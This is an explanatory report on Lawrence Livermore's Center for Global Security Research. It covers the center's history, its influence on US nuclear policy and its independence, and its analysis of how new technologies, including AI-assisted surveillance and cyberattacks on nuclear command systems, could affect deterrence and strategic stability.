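# Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research on AI and strategic stability

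## What is the Center for Global Security Research, and how is it tied to the US government?

The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) is a policy research group inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California. It studies deterrence, particularly how the United States and its allies can keep a confrontation with another nuclear power from becoming a war. The staff work without classified material, hold seminars and workshops, publish papers and advise the laboratory's leaders. Since 2018 they have also studied how artificial intelligence might make war between nuclear powers more or less likely.

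### The basic ideas

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or lead to unacceptable losses. Late in the Cold War, both superpowers kept many of their nuclear missiles in underground silos, whose locations the other side knew. American planners therefore worked on mobile missiles. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article *US Should Consider Expanding Nuclear Arsenal to Cope with China and Russia* describes two of them, a rail-based version of the Peacekeeper and a smaller, road-based missile nicknamed Midgetman. Both would have complicated Soviet targeting, but the plans were dropped because putting mobile missiles on US territory proved politically unsustainable.

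The planners wanted second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. If enough missiles survive, an attacker gains little by striking first.

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals feel no pressure to strike first and don't expect a buildup to give them a first-strike advantage. One part of it, crisis stability, concerns pressure to strike first during a confrontation. A president who expects to lose the country's missile silos within half an hour has a reason to fire before the enemy's warheads land. Hiding the missiles lets the president wait. The other part, arms race stability, concerns pressure to build more or better weapons in peacetime. The Soviet Union would have had less reason to build extra warheads if it could not have targeted the Peacekeeper missile trains with them. But each Peacekeeper also carried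 up to ten accurate warheads, which suited it to a counterforce strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces. Soviet planners could have seen the same train as a safer means of retaliation or as a better-hidden means of attack, and many arguments about stability result from ambiguities like this.

All of it depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which are the people, sensors and links used to warn of attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. A mobile missile crew cannot deter anyone if it cannot receive the order to fire, and a false order would be far worse.

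### History, leadership and money

The laboratory set up the center in 1996 as a "bridge" between scientists and policymakers, according to the center's *About* page. An older page, *About CGSR*, lists missile proliferation, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, the protection of critical infrastructure and the security implications of high-performance computing among the center's early interests. For one early report, the center drew on workshops in Livermore, in Gotemba in Japan and in Saclay in France, which covered civilian uses of nuclear technology as well as defense.

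The older page, with a 2006 copyright date, names Ambassador Ronald Lehman as director. It is uncertain when Lehman took the post and whether anyone held it before him. By about 2013, Bruce Goodwin was running the center while also serving as one of the laboratory's associate directors.

Brad Roberts replaced Goodwin in late April 2015. Roberts had spent twelve years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization in Virginia, and then four in the Obama administration as the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defense policy. That job included leading the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out what the administration thought nuclear weapons were for and which ones it wanted. Roberts then held a fellowship at Stanford and wrote a book making the case for US nuclear weapons. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think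 tank*, Roberts said the reasons for coming were to help rebuild the bridge between the technical and policy worlds and to start a national discussion of nuclear weapons and deterrence. Roberts also thought the national laboratories had lost standing since the Cold War, and wanted the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, to bring policymakers "a coherent technical message". Connecting the technical and policy worlds was also part of the center's founding mission, but speaking for the laboratories collectively is a more political aim.

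Roberts still appears as director on the Center for Global Security Research's staff list. The deputy is Michael Albertson. IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026), the program of a University of California summer school, listed him in that role in July 2026.

The Department of Energy owns and funds the laboratory, and supervises it through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for building and maintaining US warheads. A contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs the laboratory, and the University of California helps manage it. According to the same summer school program, the laboratory employs about 9,000 people and has a yearly budget of more than $3.25 billion. The center is part of the laboratory director's office. Its budget is not public, but it must be a small fraction of the laboratory's, since the center lists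 only about twenty staff.

The center sorts its work into three kinds. It invites outside speakers in order to learn what policymakers care about; it supplies analysis to the laboratory's leaders and to the national government; and it convenes workshops and commissions research, including a series of monographs, the Livermore Papers on Global Security, which began in 2016. The Center for Global Security Research lists five research themes:

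- major power rivalry and conflict
- new regional challengers
- "Deterrence Strategy 3.0"
- long-term competition
- cooperation to reduce global dangers

By its own account all of this is unclassified and "entirely nonpartisan".

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the center's analysis for the government matters. In June 2017, for instance, while the first Trump administration was preparing its Nuclear Posture Review, the center's staff compiled *A Bibliography of Background Materials Relevant to the 2017 Nuclear Posture Review*, with headings ranging from earlier reviews to arms control. The bibliography may have saved Pentagon staff some research time, but nothing in it shows that it changed anyone's decisions. Most of the center's other links to policy are similarly hard to assess.

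### Routes into policy

The center's best-documented link to the government is through its people. Albertson spent sixteen years in the federal government, working at the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, and in intelligence. From 2018 to 2020, according to IGCC's *Mike Albertson* profile, he worked in the Pentagon's nuclear policy office and held talks with NATO and Asian allies on extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory job advertisement for a senior analyst at the center also lists work in "the executive or legislative branch" among the relevant backgrounds.

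People also move from the center into government. Brian Radzinsky was a postdoctoral fellow at the center, moved to the Pentagon's nuclear policy office in 2023 and returned in 2026 as a senior fellow. The center's biography, *Dr. Brian Radzinsky*, credits Radzinsky with helping to develop nuclear employment guidance, the instructions that govern how the military plans to use nuclear weapons, and with developing US policy on NATO's nuclear deterrence. Radzinsky did that work as a government adviser, so it is evidence of what the center's alumni do, but little evidence of whether officials act on the center's papers.

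The center's best-known meeting is Strategic Weapons in the 21st Century, a yearly symposium that Livermore and Los Alamos host together. According to Miller, Durkalec and colleagues (2018) in *Strategic Weapons in the 21st Century*, about two hundred experts from the weapons laboratories, the government, the military, think tanks, universities and foreign partners attended that year's meeting in Washington. Speakers talk on condition that nobody attributes their remarks to them, so the published summaries report what participants said without naming them. Neither the laboratory nor the government has endorsed those remarks.

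Much of the discussion at the nineteenth symposium, in May 2025, was about speed. In *Continuity and Change in U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, Hoell, Wesson and colleagues (2025) report complaints that people had come to treat the "program of record", the list of approved nuclear modernization projects that dates from about 2010, as sacred. Planners developed it with only Russia in mind as a major adversary, and China has since expanded its arsenal. Participants worried that the SLCM-N, a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines, might not arrive until the mid-2030s. One panelist proposed a "mini" posture review to give the laboratories early direction without waiting for a full one. Others defended arms control, including some who thought it could solve some problems that would otherwise call for new weapons. Participants were interested in artificial intelligence mostly as a way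 to design and build warheads faster.

The discussion of allies was more troubled. The panelists agreed that extended deterrence depends on having enough conventional and nuclear forces to defend an ally without exposing an American city, not on persuading allies that a president would sacrifice an American city for one of theirs. But South Koreans were reportedly now asking whether Washington had the will to protect them at all, and extra weapons do not settle that question.

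A year later, Sandia joined as a host and the head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, spoke. In *NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams Remarks at SW21* (Williams, 2026), he called the program of record "necessary but insufficient" and said the NNSA would no longer put stockpile stewardship first, meaning the scientific upkeep of existing warheads. He promised an organization built around production, with new weapons in the field within five years instead of ten or more, and two new nuclear capabilities by 2028.

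The 2026 policy seems to reflect complaints made at the 2025 meeting, but the meeting did not necessarily cause the change. Williams credited a growing consensus in Congress and between the NNSA and the Pentagon, and a bipartisan commission on US strategic posture had already urged Congress in 2023 to go beyond the program of record. The symposium gave people who held this view a place to repeat it to one another with officials in the room, but it is unclear whether it changed any official's mind.

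The study group on China, which Roberts chaired and which reported in 2023, suggests influence more strongly than access alone does. By Roberts's own account to The Washington Times (2023), Admiral Charles Richard, the commander of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, had requested the report. The group's eighteen members included an earlier commander, General Robert Kehler, and two former Trump administration officials, Robert Soofer and Elbridge Colby.

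The group argued that the United States would soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China, that might act together or exploit each other's wars. It called existing US forces "only marginally sufficient" for current needs and worse for future ones. In the near term, it wanted to respond to three new Chinese missile fields by putting back on American missiles the warheads that the United States had removed under New START, the treaty that capped deployed US and Russian strategic warheads at 1,550 each. For the 2030s, when the size of China's force would be uncertain, it wanted more varied weapons for defending allies, including the SLCM-N. It also proposed seriously considering making some land-based missiles road-mobile. As with the Midgetman, the argument was that mobile missiles could survive an attack without making a president more dependent on launching while the enemy's warheads were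 still in the air, and that they would be insurance if someone learned to find submarines. ExecutiveGov counted about 60 recommendations in all.

The chairman of the House subcommittee on strategic forces praised the report, and Roberts presented it in a defense speaker series in June 2023 (SMA, *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer*, 2023). The White House was less enthusiastic, and that same month President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, repeated that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors' combined forces (Arms Control Association, *Why We Must Reject Calls for a U.S. Nuclear Buildup*). The study group's case for additional warheads does not strictly require outnumbering them either, but its emphasis is plainly different. The SLCM-N has since entered the program of record, but Republicans in Congress had been pressing for it before the study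 appeared, so the group can take at most part of the credit.

Contacts with China have been unofficial, and the center has played a limited part in them. American and Chinese experts met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half of them in Beijing and half in Hawaii, with serving officials and officers attending in a private capacity. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) explains that a Pentagon agency paid about $5 million for the meetings over the years and hired other institutions to organize them. After the Americans ended the series, the center and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association convened a review in September 2020, with about a dozen experts from each country.

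Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, wrote in that volume that the talks had deepened understanding on both sides. Chinese participants had explained their worries about American missile defenses and about non-nuclear weapons that might threaten China's deterrent, while Americans had asked how far to trust China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In later years the agenda also included artificial intelligence. Pacific Forum (2024), which organized many of the meetings, says they were meant to learn what China wanted, without determining US policy, and to lay a foundation for official talks. They failed to lay that foundation. The two defense ministries had held one official discussion of nuclear issues, in 2008, and China's refusal to agree to a regular one was among the reasons the Americans stopped paying for the meetings.

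The center has kept working on the subject. *Back from the Brink* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), written for a workshop in May 2026, sets out questions about what the United States, Russia and China would want to discuss if they agreed to talk. Allied experts attend the yearly symposium, where they can tell American officials directly what worries them. This access is useful, but the summaries do not link any change in US commitments to it.

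### The question of independence

Because the center is inside a weapons laboratory, its analysts can learn things that analysts at other think tanks cannot. Livermore is one of only two US laboratories authorized to work on every aspect of nuclear weapons technology, and the center has long presented this as a source of both quality and credibility. Its senior analysts must hold a high-level security clearance and are expected to help with other work in the laboratory, although the center's publications are unclassified. An analyst writing about how quickly the United States could field a new warhead can ask a colleague who builds warheads. But outside readers cannot always tell how much of a judgment rests on knowledge the author is not free to share.

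The laboratory also depends on nuclear weapons work, which could make some questions uncomfortable to press. Three of the six panels at the 2025 symposium covered the new administration's policy, the changing security environment and extended deterrence. The other three covered how to carry out the modernization program, adapt it and break with slow habits of work. One agenda item was about what adaptations were necessary, "if any", but no panel was about whether the country could manage with fewer weapons. In 2026 Williams went further and urged the audience to find creative ways of winning public support for the nuclear mission. An agency head may reasonably ask that of employees, but it is an awkward request to make of researchers whose job includes working out whether the policy is right.

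The China study treated the arrival of a second nuclear peer as a new problem that required a broad rethinking of US policy. Lynn Rusten, an arms control official in the Obama White House, responded in Air & Space Forces Magazine that Russia would match any American buildup and that US choices would also influence China's, so Washington should try restraint and negotiation first. *Understanding the Two Nuclear Peer Debate* (Mount, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by a private foundation, questions the premise. In it, Adam Mount argues that having to deter two nuclear adversaries does not necessarily create a new kind of problem for US nuclear forces, and Hans Kristensen argues that China's expected arsenal does not make it a peer. The center's group would have done well to address these objections at the outset, because if Mount is right, the case for many of its 60 recommendations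 is considerably weaker.

There is evidence on the other side. The same study group expected a renewed debate over whether the United States should keep requiring the ability to strike an enemy's nuclear forces, which is central to American nuclear strategy. Roberts published Yao's account of the dialogue alongside American ones. John Warden, who wrote a chapter of the foundation-funded study, also helped prepare the summary of a center workshop on the three-way nuclear balance, *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026). But Warden's chapter was about cooperation between Russia and China, and Mount raised the sharpest doubts.

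The center says that its work is nonpartisan and that it draws on partners in the United States and abroad. Disclaimers in its publications state that authors speak for themselves. The claim of nonpartisanship seems sound, since Roberts served under Obama and Trump appointees sat on the China study group. But presidents of both parties have backed nuclear modernization, so a center could be fair to Democrats and Republicans without ever having to ask whether its own laboratory should do less.

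## How does the center think new technology changes deterrence?

When the center took up artificial intelligence in 2018, its staff already had some settled ideas about new technology. Zachary Davis, a senior fellow, had spent years asking why some civilian technologies become weapons while most do not. Participants in the center's deterrence workshops had discussed wars that begin with attacks on satellites and computer networks. Roberts had an account of how Russia and China might expect to beat the United States in a limited war. These ideas are only loosely connected, and some of the best objections to them appear in the center's own publications.

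### Strategic latency

Strategic latency is the unrealized potential of a technology, often a civilian one, to shift military or political power. Zachary Davis (2011), in *Strategic Latency and World Order*, described it as a condition in which technologies that could bring a military or economic advantage "remain untapped". Davis then edited a book, *Strategic Latency and World Power* (2014), with Ronald Lehman, the center's former director, and Michael Nacht, a Berkeley professor who had served in the Pentagon. It covered 3D printing, lasers and robotics, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Laboratory publishes national security book*. In the introduction to a second volume, *Strategic Latency: Red, White, and Blue*, Davis and Nacht (2018) write that most technologies have latency because they can do both good and harm.

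By then the definition had become so broad that it excluded very little. One contributor to the 2018 book, Daniel Tapia-Jimenez, offers a narrower test, under which a technology is strategic if it meets at least two of five conditions, such as changing what people can technically do, how they interact, or what they believe. Tapia-Jimenez's historical example is the submarine-launched missile, which was a new weapon and also changed ideas about deterrence.

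Davis's main evidence for latency is that countries often don't build weapons they could build. Many have had the means to make nuclear weapons, but only nine have an arsenal today. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil came close and then stopped. Chemical and biological weapons have also spread much less than expected given access to the underlying technology. Davis concludes that access is seldom the main limit. Cost, doubts about military usefulness, international norms and domestic politics all hold governments back, and a government is most likely to overcome these restraints when it fears for its own security.

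Governments used to control most important technologies, but Davis points out that new ones now tend to come from private companies. In 2011 Davis also worried that small-scale manufacturing would let individuals make weapons of mass destruction at home. In 2018 Davis and Nacht were less worried, expecting terrorists to keep improving their methods with new technology but thinking truly strategic effects unlikely.

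The 2018 book's chapter on Chinese neuroscience, by Celeste Chen, Jacob Andriola and James Giordano, illustrates why latency is hard to see. The Chinese government first builds up talent, partly by giving foreign researchers visiting professorships at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese publications in the field rose from 1,612 in 2007 to 6,664 in 2015. Companies then turn research into products, under intellectual property rules loose enough for the state to take what it wants. Finally, officials can direct the results to military programs. Chen, Andriola and Giordano are particularly suspicious of Project 863, a state technology program begun in 1986, which US counterintelligence officials accuse of funding the secret acquisition of American technology. Treaties forbid China from making biological or chemical weapons but allow research with both medical and military uses.

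Most of this activity would look the same if China had no military purpose. The number of neuroscience papers, for example, would rise whether Beijing wanted treatments for dementia or ways to disorient enemy soldiers. The counts are therefore good evidence of China's capacity but only weak evidence of its intent. The authors also concede that heavy state control could discourage companies and slow innovation, in which case some of the capacity might never appear.

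Much of this would fit under the term "dual-use", which export officials apply to items with both civilian and military uses when deciding what a country may buy. Latency adds a claim about timing. If Davis is right, dangerous capabilities will often go unused for decades, and governments will turn them into weapons when they feel threatened, with or without new technology. Davis's example is Japan, which has plutonium and a civilian rocket program and is supposedly "a few screwdriver turns" from a bomb. Davis thinks Japan's continued confidence in American protection may decide whether it builds one. If that confidence collapsed, Japan could become a nuclear power using technology it already owns, without any earlier change in its dual-use imports.

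This prediction is useful but not very specific. Davis wrote that nobody could predict which latent capabilities would change world history. Davis and Nacht call their book a "heuristic device" and doubt that predictive models will work. The Hoover Institution has since proposed criteria for strategic technological surprise, sorted by stage of innovation, but it also describes its framework as provisional.

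C. Wes Spain, another contributor to the 2018 volume, worries about false alarms. Spain looks at biological threats and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and argues that intelligence agencies and their staff have incentives to exaggerate some dangers and ignore others. The idea of latency could easily make this worse, because almost any advanced laboratory has some potential for harm. Lehman's chapter partly answers this concern. The United States did well after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, because it could respond, and Lehman thinks preserving that ability matters more than reacting to every advance that might become a threat. This seems right as a way to cope with bad forecasts, though an intelligence agency must still decide what to watch.

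Joseph Pilat raises a more basic objection, arguing that few if any current technologies can match the effect of nuclear weapons on world politics. By that standard, neither cyberattacks nor AI would count as truly strategic. Davis and Nacht agree up to a point, since their chapter on terrorism treats nuclear weapons as the only potential game changers. But a technology can upset nuclear strategy without being very destructive. If software helped a country find its rival's mobile missiles, the country could use existing weapons to threaten the rival's second-strike capability. Davis later applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019), calling the technology "loaded with latent military potential".

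A third volume, *Strategic Latency Unleashed* (2021), considers what technological change means for American special operations forces. One chapter, Blanken and Swintek's *Special Operations Forces as a Rapid Prototyping Laboratory* (2021), treats those forces as a place to try out new equipment quickly. The project began with questions about why technologies lie unused, and by this volume it also covered getting American forces to use them.

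### How an attack on a satellite becomes a nuclear problem

Cross-domain deterrence means using capabilities in one domain, such as cyberspace or space, to deter attacks in another. For example, a government might threaten to answer a cyberattack on its power grid with an air strike. Such a threat can also involve nuclear weapons. Hoell and colleagues report that the discussion of allies at the 2025 symposium on strategic weapons began from the view that the United States must extend its nuclear deterrent to cover non-nuclear strategic attacks on them as well as nuclear ones.

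The laboratory held its first seminar on the subject in November 2014. *Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Notes* (Vince, 2015) describes its topic as how nuclear deterrence, advanced conventional weapons, cyber warfare and conflict in space interact, and how this affects the calculations of potential adversaries. The difficulty is that the same equipment often serves both conventional and nuclear forces.

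Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan with conventional weapons. American infrared satellites detect missile launches and give ships and bases in the region a few minutes' warning. A Chinese commander blinds some of those satellites to make China's conventional missiles harder to intercept. But the satellites are also used to detect nuclear missiles heading toward the United States, and officers in Washington cannot tell whether the commander wanted to win a battle or to hide a first strike. As a precaution, they disperse bombers and send more submarines to sea. Chinese intelligence notices, and Beijing has to consider whether the United States is preparing to strike first. Neither government has decided to use nuclear weapons, but crisis stability has weakened because both are more afraid of waiting.

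Computer networks add another ambiguity, because access that lets a spy read messages may also let the spy block or alter them. The victim of an intrusion therefore cannot easily distinguish espionage from preparation for an attack. If the network carries orders to both conventional and nuclear forces, it is part of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), and the victim has to consider that the intruder may be preparing to attack that system. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, from the first Trump administration, listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

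Such a threat could well discourage an enemy from interfering with the satellites. If it fails, though, the president must either carry it out or be seen to back down. Separate satellites for nuclear and conventional forces would remove some of the ambiguity, but they would cost a lot, and an enemy might then feel freer to attack the conventional ones.

The center's later meetings turned from describing this problem to planning for it. The third seminar, in 2016, used a tabletop exercise to work toward a "comprehensive and integrated" approach to deterrence, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Towards Integrated Strategic Deterrence*. *Multi-Domain Strategic Competition* (Durkalec, Gasser and Shykov, 2019) reports that about 80 people, including allied experts, met in November 2018 to discuss the rewards of competing across several domains as well as the risks. Roberts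 presented the findings three months later, according to SMA's *The Rewards and Risks of Multi-Domain Strategic Competition* (2019). The December 2020 workshop gave special attention to escalation in regional wars, and the Center for Global Security Research's *The 2021 Defense Strategy Review and Modern Strategic Conflict* presents the subject as a matter for the next administration's defense review. Participants in the 2025 symposium were still worried about space and wanted the government to make managing risks there a priority.

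In *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats*, James Lewis questions an assumption behind all this planning, that opponents will read a threat correctly. Some may misread it, and others may not feel threatened. Crossing domains probably makes misreading more likely, since governments haven't agreed on, for example, how many disabled satellites are equivalent to a bombed port. A government also can't demonstrate a cyber weapon to make its threat more believable without helping the enemy block it.

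Integrated planning is at best a partial answer to Lewis, because an exercise can help American officials agree on what they would do but cannot ensure that officials in Beijing will understand. Talks might do more. Peczeli and colleagues included an essay by Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, in the reading list for the center's May 2026 workshop. Li reports that Chinese experts are very concerned that emerging technologies could set off an unintended nuclear conflict, and suggests that the two countries could explore the subject together.

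### Roberts on how a limited war might be won

Roberts came to the center in 2015 hoping to renew its thinking about "potential new forms of strategic conflict". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said at the time that this meant better understanding "red and blue", the military's shorthand for an adversary's strategy and one's own. In *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, published by Stanford University Press the same year, Roberts argues that the United States had reduced its arsenal and its reliance on nuclear weapons since the Cold War, but other nuclear powers had not followed. Roberts therefore considers further unilateral cuts unwise, particularly because allies depend on American protection, and favors modernizing the force while continuing to seek arms control.

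American restraint may have looked much less impressive from Beijing, because while the United States was removing warheads, it was also getting better at finding and destroying other countries' missiles. In a 2025 article that is also on the center's 2026 reading list, Fiona Cunningham finds that the American pursuit of counterforce technology has long driven China's nuclear modernization. China used to respond by making its retaliatory force harder to destroy, without seeking a large and varied arsenal. But it is now building capabilities that go beyond what its own nuclear experts say it needs, and Cunningham thinks something other than the nuclear balance with Washington may be part of the reason.

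Roberts's later work, especially the 2020 Livermore Paper *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, examines the role such forces might play in a war. A theory of victory explains why a series of military and political moves should make the enemy give up. Russia and China know they might lose a long conventional war against the United States and its allies, so they need a way to keep the war short and limited.

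In a Russian version, troops seize part of a Baltic state before NATO can reinforce it. Moscow then threatens European capitals, hoping some governments will refuse to keep fighting. If the alliance holds, Russia can attack satellites and networks, then ports and air bases, and it can use a few nuclear weapons or threaten to do so. With each step, Russia bets that it cares more about the outcome than the United States does, and that an American president will eventually decide the territory isn't worth the next risk. A Chinese campaign against Taiwan might follow a similar logic, although China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first makes the nuclear step less certain.

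The American, or "blue", theory of victory has to make each of these bets look bad. US and allied forces would need to prevent a quick seizure and keep fighting after attacks on their satellites. They would also need a credible response to limited nuclear use short of destroying Russia, because a Russian leader who expected destruction anyway would have little reason to hold back. Roberts complains that Moscow and Beijing have thought harder about this kind of war than Washington has.

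Some of the same reasoning appears in the 2025 symposium summary. Participants discussed a finding of the bipartisan commission on strategic posture that deterrence is more fragile in the regions around Russia and China than between the great powers' homelands. To convince Russia that it could not win, one panelist proposed a "regional triad" in Europe, presumably meaning nuclear weapons that NATO could deliver from land, sea and air. The commission wanted more missile defense because, it argued, Russia and China hope to keep the United States out of a regional war by threatening American territory.

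All of this assumes that the adversary acts on strategic calculation. In a 2025 paper that Peczeli and colleagues summarize, Christopher Ford, a former State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, offers two other explanations for Russia's behavior. The Kremlin may value nuclear weapons for the status they bring, or it may have developed something like a cultish fixation on them. If either explains much of Russian policy, a new American cruise missile might not change Moscow's mind as a blue theory predicts. Ford also lists game theory as an explanation and does not treat the three as exclusive, so Roberts could still be partly right. Roberts's account seems more reliable on how Russia could fight, which planners need to know in any case, than on what Russian leaders believe.

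### Stability among three nuclear powers

The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which Roberts led, made strategic stability at lower force levels one of its aims and proposed talks on the subject with Russia and China. China's arsenal has since grown, which has made it harder to say what a stable balance would look like.

One reason is that the United States and Russia cannot each match the other's arsenal and China's combined. Let A, R and C be the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. If A ≥ R + C and R ≥ A + C, adding the two conditions gives A + R ≥ A + R + 2C, which is impossible unless China has no weapons. The contradiction disappears if each country wants only a second-strike capability. Each could keep, say, 200 warheads that would survive an attack, provided that none of the three acquired the means to find those warheads beforehand or intercept them in flight. But American strategy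 also requires the ability to hit enemy nuclear forces, so the United States needs more weapons as those forces grow.

A study group convened by the United States Institute of Peace concluded in February 2025 that the long-standing American approach to stability had failed and would keep failing. It called for a new strategy that gives priority to deterrence and refocuses diplomacy. The center keeps the report on its website and assigned it for the May 2026 workshop. Roberts may not agree with every conclusion, but the report's emphasis is close to that of the China study group Roberts chaired. Both keep stability as the goal and put stronger deterrence first among the means of achieving it.

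Li Bin says Chinese scholars see the United States abandoning the principle of strategic stability while asking China to discuss it, and many conclude that China must make its own deterrent more credible. Their view has some merit. Participants in the center's 2025 symposium acknowledged that Russia and China oppose Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, because they expect it to weaken their confidence in their own deterrents. Washington regards Golden Dome as protection against coercion, but it can give Beijing a reason to build more missiles.

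When New START expired in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued for the administration that limits on the United States and Russia alone could no longer produce stability, and that American restraint would not bind any other country. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, added that American planners must prepare for the worst as long as China conceals its intentions and capabilities. Yeaw has a point about secrecy, but Li's colleagues also advise Beijing to prepare for the worst.

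Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar whose work is on the same reading list, argues that the United States should restrain its strategic capabilities, and that China should stop seeing arms control mainly as a way to hold it back and set up a government-wide process for making decisions about it. Wu also wants the two countries to keep talking while they make these changes, because a stable balance between unequal arsenals would be new to both.

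## How did the center think AI could affect the risk of nuclear war?

The center's first detailed work on AI was a workshop in September 2018, and Davis drew on its discussions in a March 2019 paper. Their combined argument was that AI would probably not overturn the logic of nuclear deterrence, but could frighten governments into riskier postures and leave them less time to think in a crisis.

### The workshop and the paper

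*Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarizes the two-day workshop that the center hosted with Technology for Global Security, a nongovernmental organization. Policymakers, scholars, technical experts and people from private companies discussed whether the United States should change its approach to nuclear deterrence because of AI. As in the center's other summaries, the views are the participants' own.

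The participants disagreed about how seriously to take the technology. Some said an AI arms race had already begun. In their view, no government could tell how much its rivals were gaining from AI, so each felt it had to compete, and its efforts then alarmed the others. Other participants thought people were exaggerating. They said it was too early to put AI into lethal weapons, because algorithms often misread data and researchers could not always explain the results. The workshop's reading list, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss, 2018), paired an article that called the competition an arms race with one by Elsa Kania, who thought the comparison too simple.

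Both camps could be right, since governments may race to field software that doesn't work very well. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the risk is greatest when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy an algorithm but nobody has solved its safety problems.

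Davis asked which military uses of AI were likely soon, which could affect nuclear deterrence, and how deterrence was connected to regional stability. Davis mostly used "AI" to mean software that recognizes patterns in large amounts of data. Much of this software, such as programs for steering drones or running war games, seemed unlikely to upset nuclear stability directly, but software that helped one country find another's nuclear weapons could.

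### How better sensors could encourage a first strike

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means finding and tracking targets with sensors and analysis. Satellites and drones already collect far more data than people can examine. Davis expected AI to sort through this data quickly enough to locate moving targets, including mobile missiles.

Besides good ISR, an attacker attempting a disarming strike would need weapons precise enough to destroy most of the victim's missiles, and missile defenses to intercept any that the victim fired back. AI could improve both by guiding the weapons and helping the defenses pick out and track incoming warheads. Gasser and colleagues report that some workshop participants thought an advanced military might even attempt such a strike without nuclear weapons.

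Such a strike was not yet possible in 2018, according to the same summary. But a government that merely suspects its rival of planning one has reason to protect itself. It could build more mobile launchers or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack. Davis saw Vladimir Putin's 2018 boasts about weapons no defense could stop as a similar precaution, meant to keep Russian retaliation certain.

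Launch on warning protects the missiles but makes a false alarm much more dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors. If Petrov had trusted the machine, Horowitz writes, nuclear war could easily have followed. China may be especially tempted to take this risk. Loss included an article by Lora Saalman, who argues that Chinese analysts worry much more than Americans do about failing to detect a stealthy attack. The changes China makes to avoid missing an attack could make it more likely to respond to a false alarm.

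### Speed, bad data and cyberattacks

Davis used the Cuban missile crisis to illustrate the danger of speed. On October 19, 1962, three days into the crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Kennedy held off, and diplomacy ended the crisis by the end of the month. Davis feared that AI-guided operations would move too fast for this kind of diplomacy, particularly since the battle systems under discussion when Davis wrote did not account for what diplomats were doing.

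The example is good evidence that delay can be valuable, but weaker evidence that AI would prevent delay, since a president with faster intelligence could still choose to wait. The pressure to act becomes serious when both sides can act quickly, because the side that waits may lose its forces while its diplomats are talking.

Bad data could lead to strikes on the wrong targets. Records may be out of date, or decoys may fool image-recognition software. An enemy may also corrupt the data, and operators who cannot see how the software reached its answer may not notice. The workshop's precedent was the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve AI but had lasting political consequences. Davis warned that even a 90% success rate could mislead commanders.

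The usual remedy is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an automated system's action before it happens. Davis expected there to be many people in the loop, with different services and agencies each controlling part of a fast operation. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

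AI could help an attacker find weak points in a country's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) network. A cyberattack on NC3 could threaten the country's ability to retaliate even if it damaged no missiles. Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces may feel they must fire while they still can, which Davis calls a "use it or lose it" situation.

An attacker could also create this pressure by accident. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) imagines software that plans a conventional war as efficiently as possible and selects as targets command posts that also control nuclear forces. Human commanders might approve the strikes without noticing the problem. Ford thinks this could be much more dangerous than AI inside the nuclear command system itself. The center's work on cross-domain deterrence described the same problem with satellites, but here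 people would have less time to recognize it.

### How AI could reduce the risk

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Gasser and colleagues report that it might improve early-warning radar and help defenders detect intruders in command networks. If software recognizes a missile launch sooner, leaders have more time to decide whether the warning is real. But no large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train such software on simulated ones. Horowitz thinks this would increase the risk of error.

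Davis hoped that AI would strengthen conventional deterrence for allies. Russia and China have built systems to keep American forces out of their regions. If AI helped the United States find and defeat those systems, allies would have more confidence in American protection, and an attacker would have less hope of a quick victory. Davis expected widespread use of AI in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance to affect regional stability within five to ten years, initially favoring the United States and its allies.

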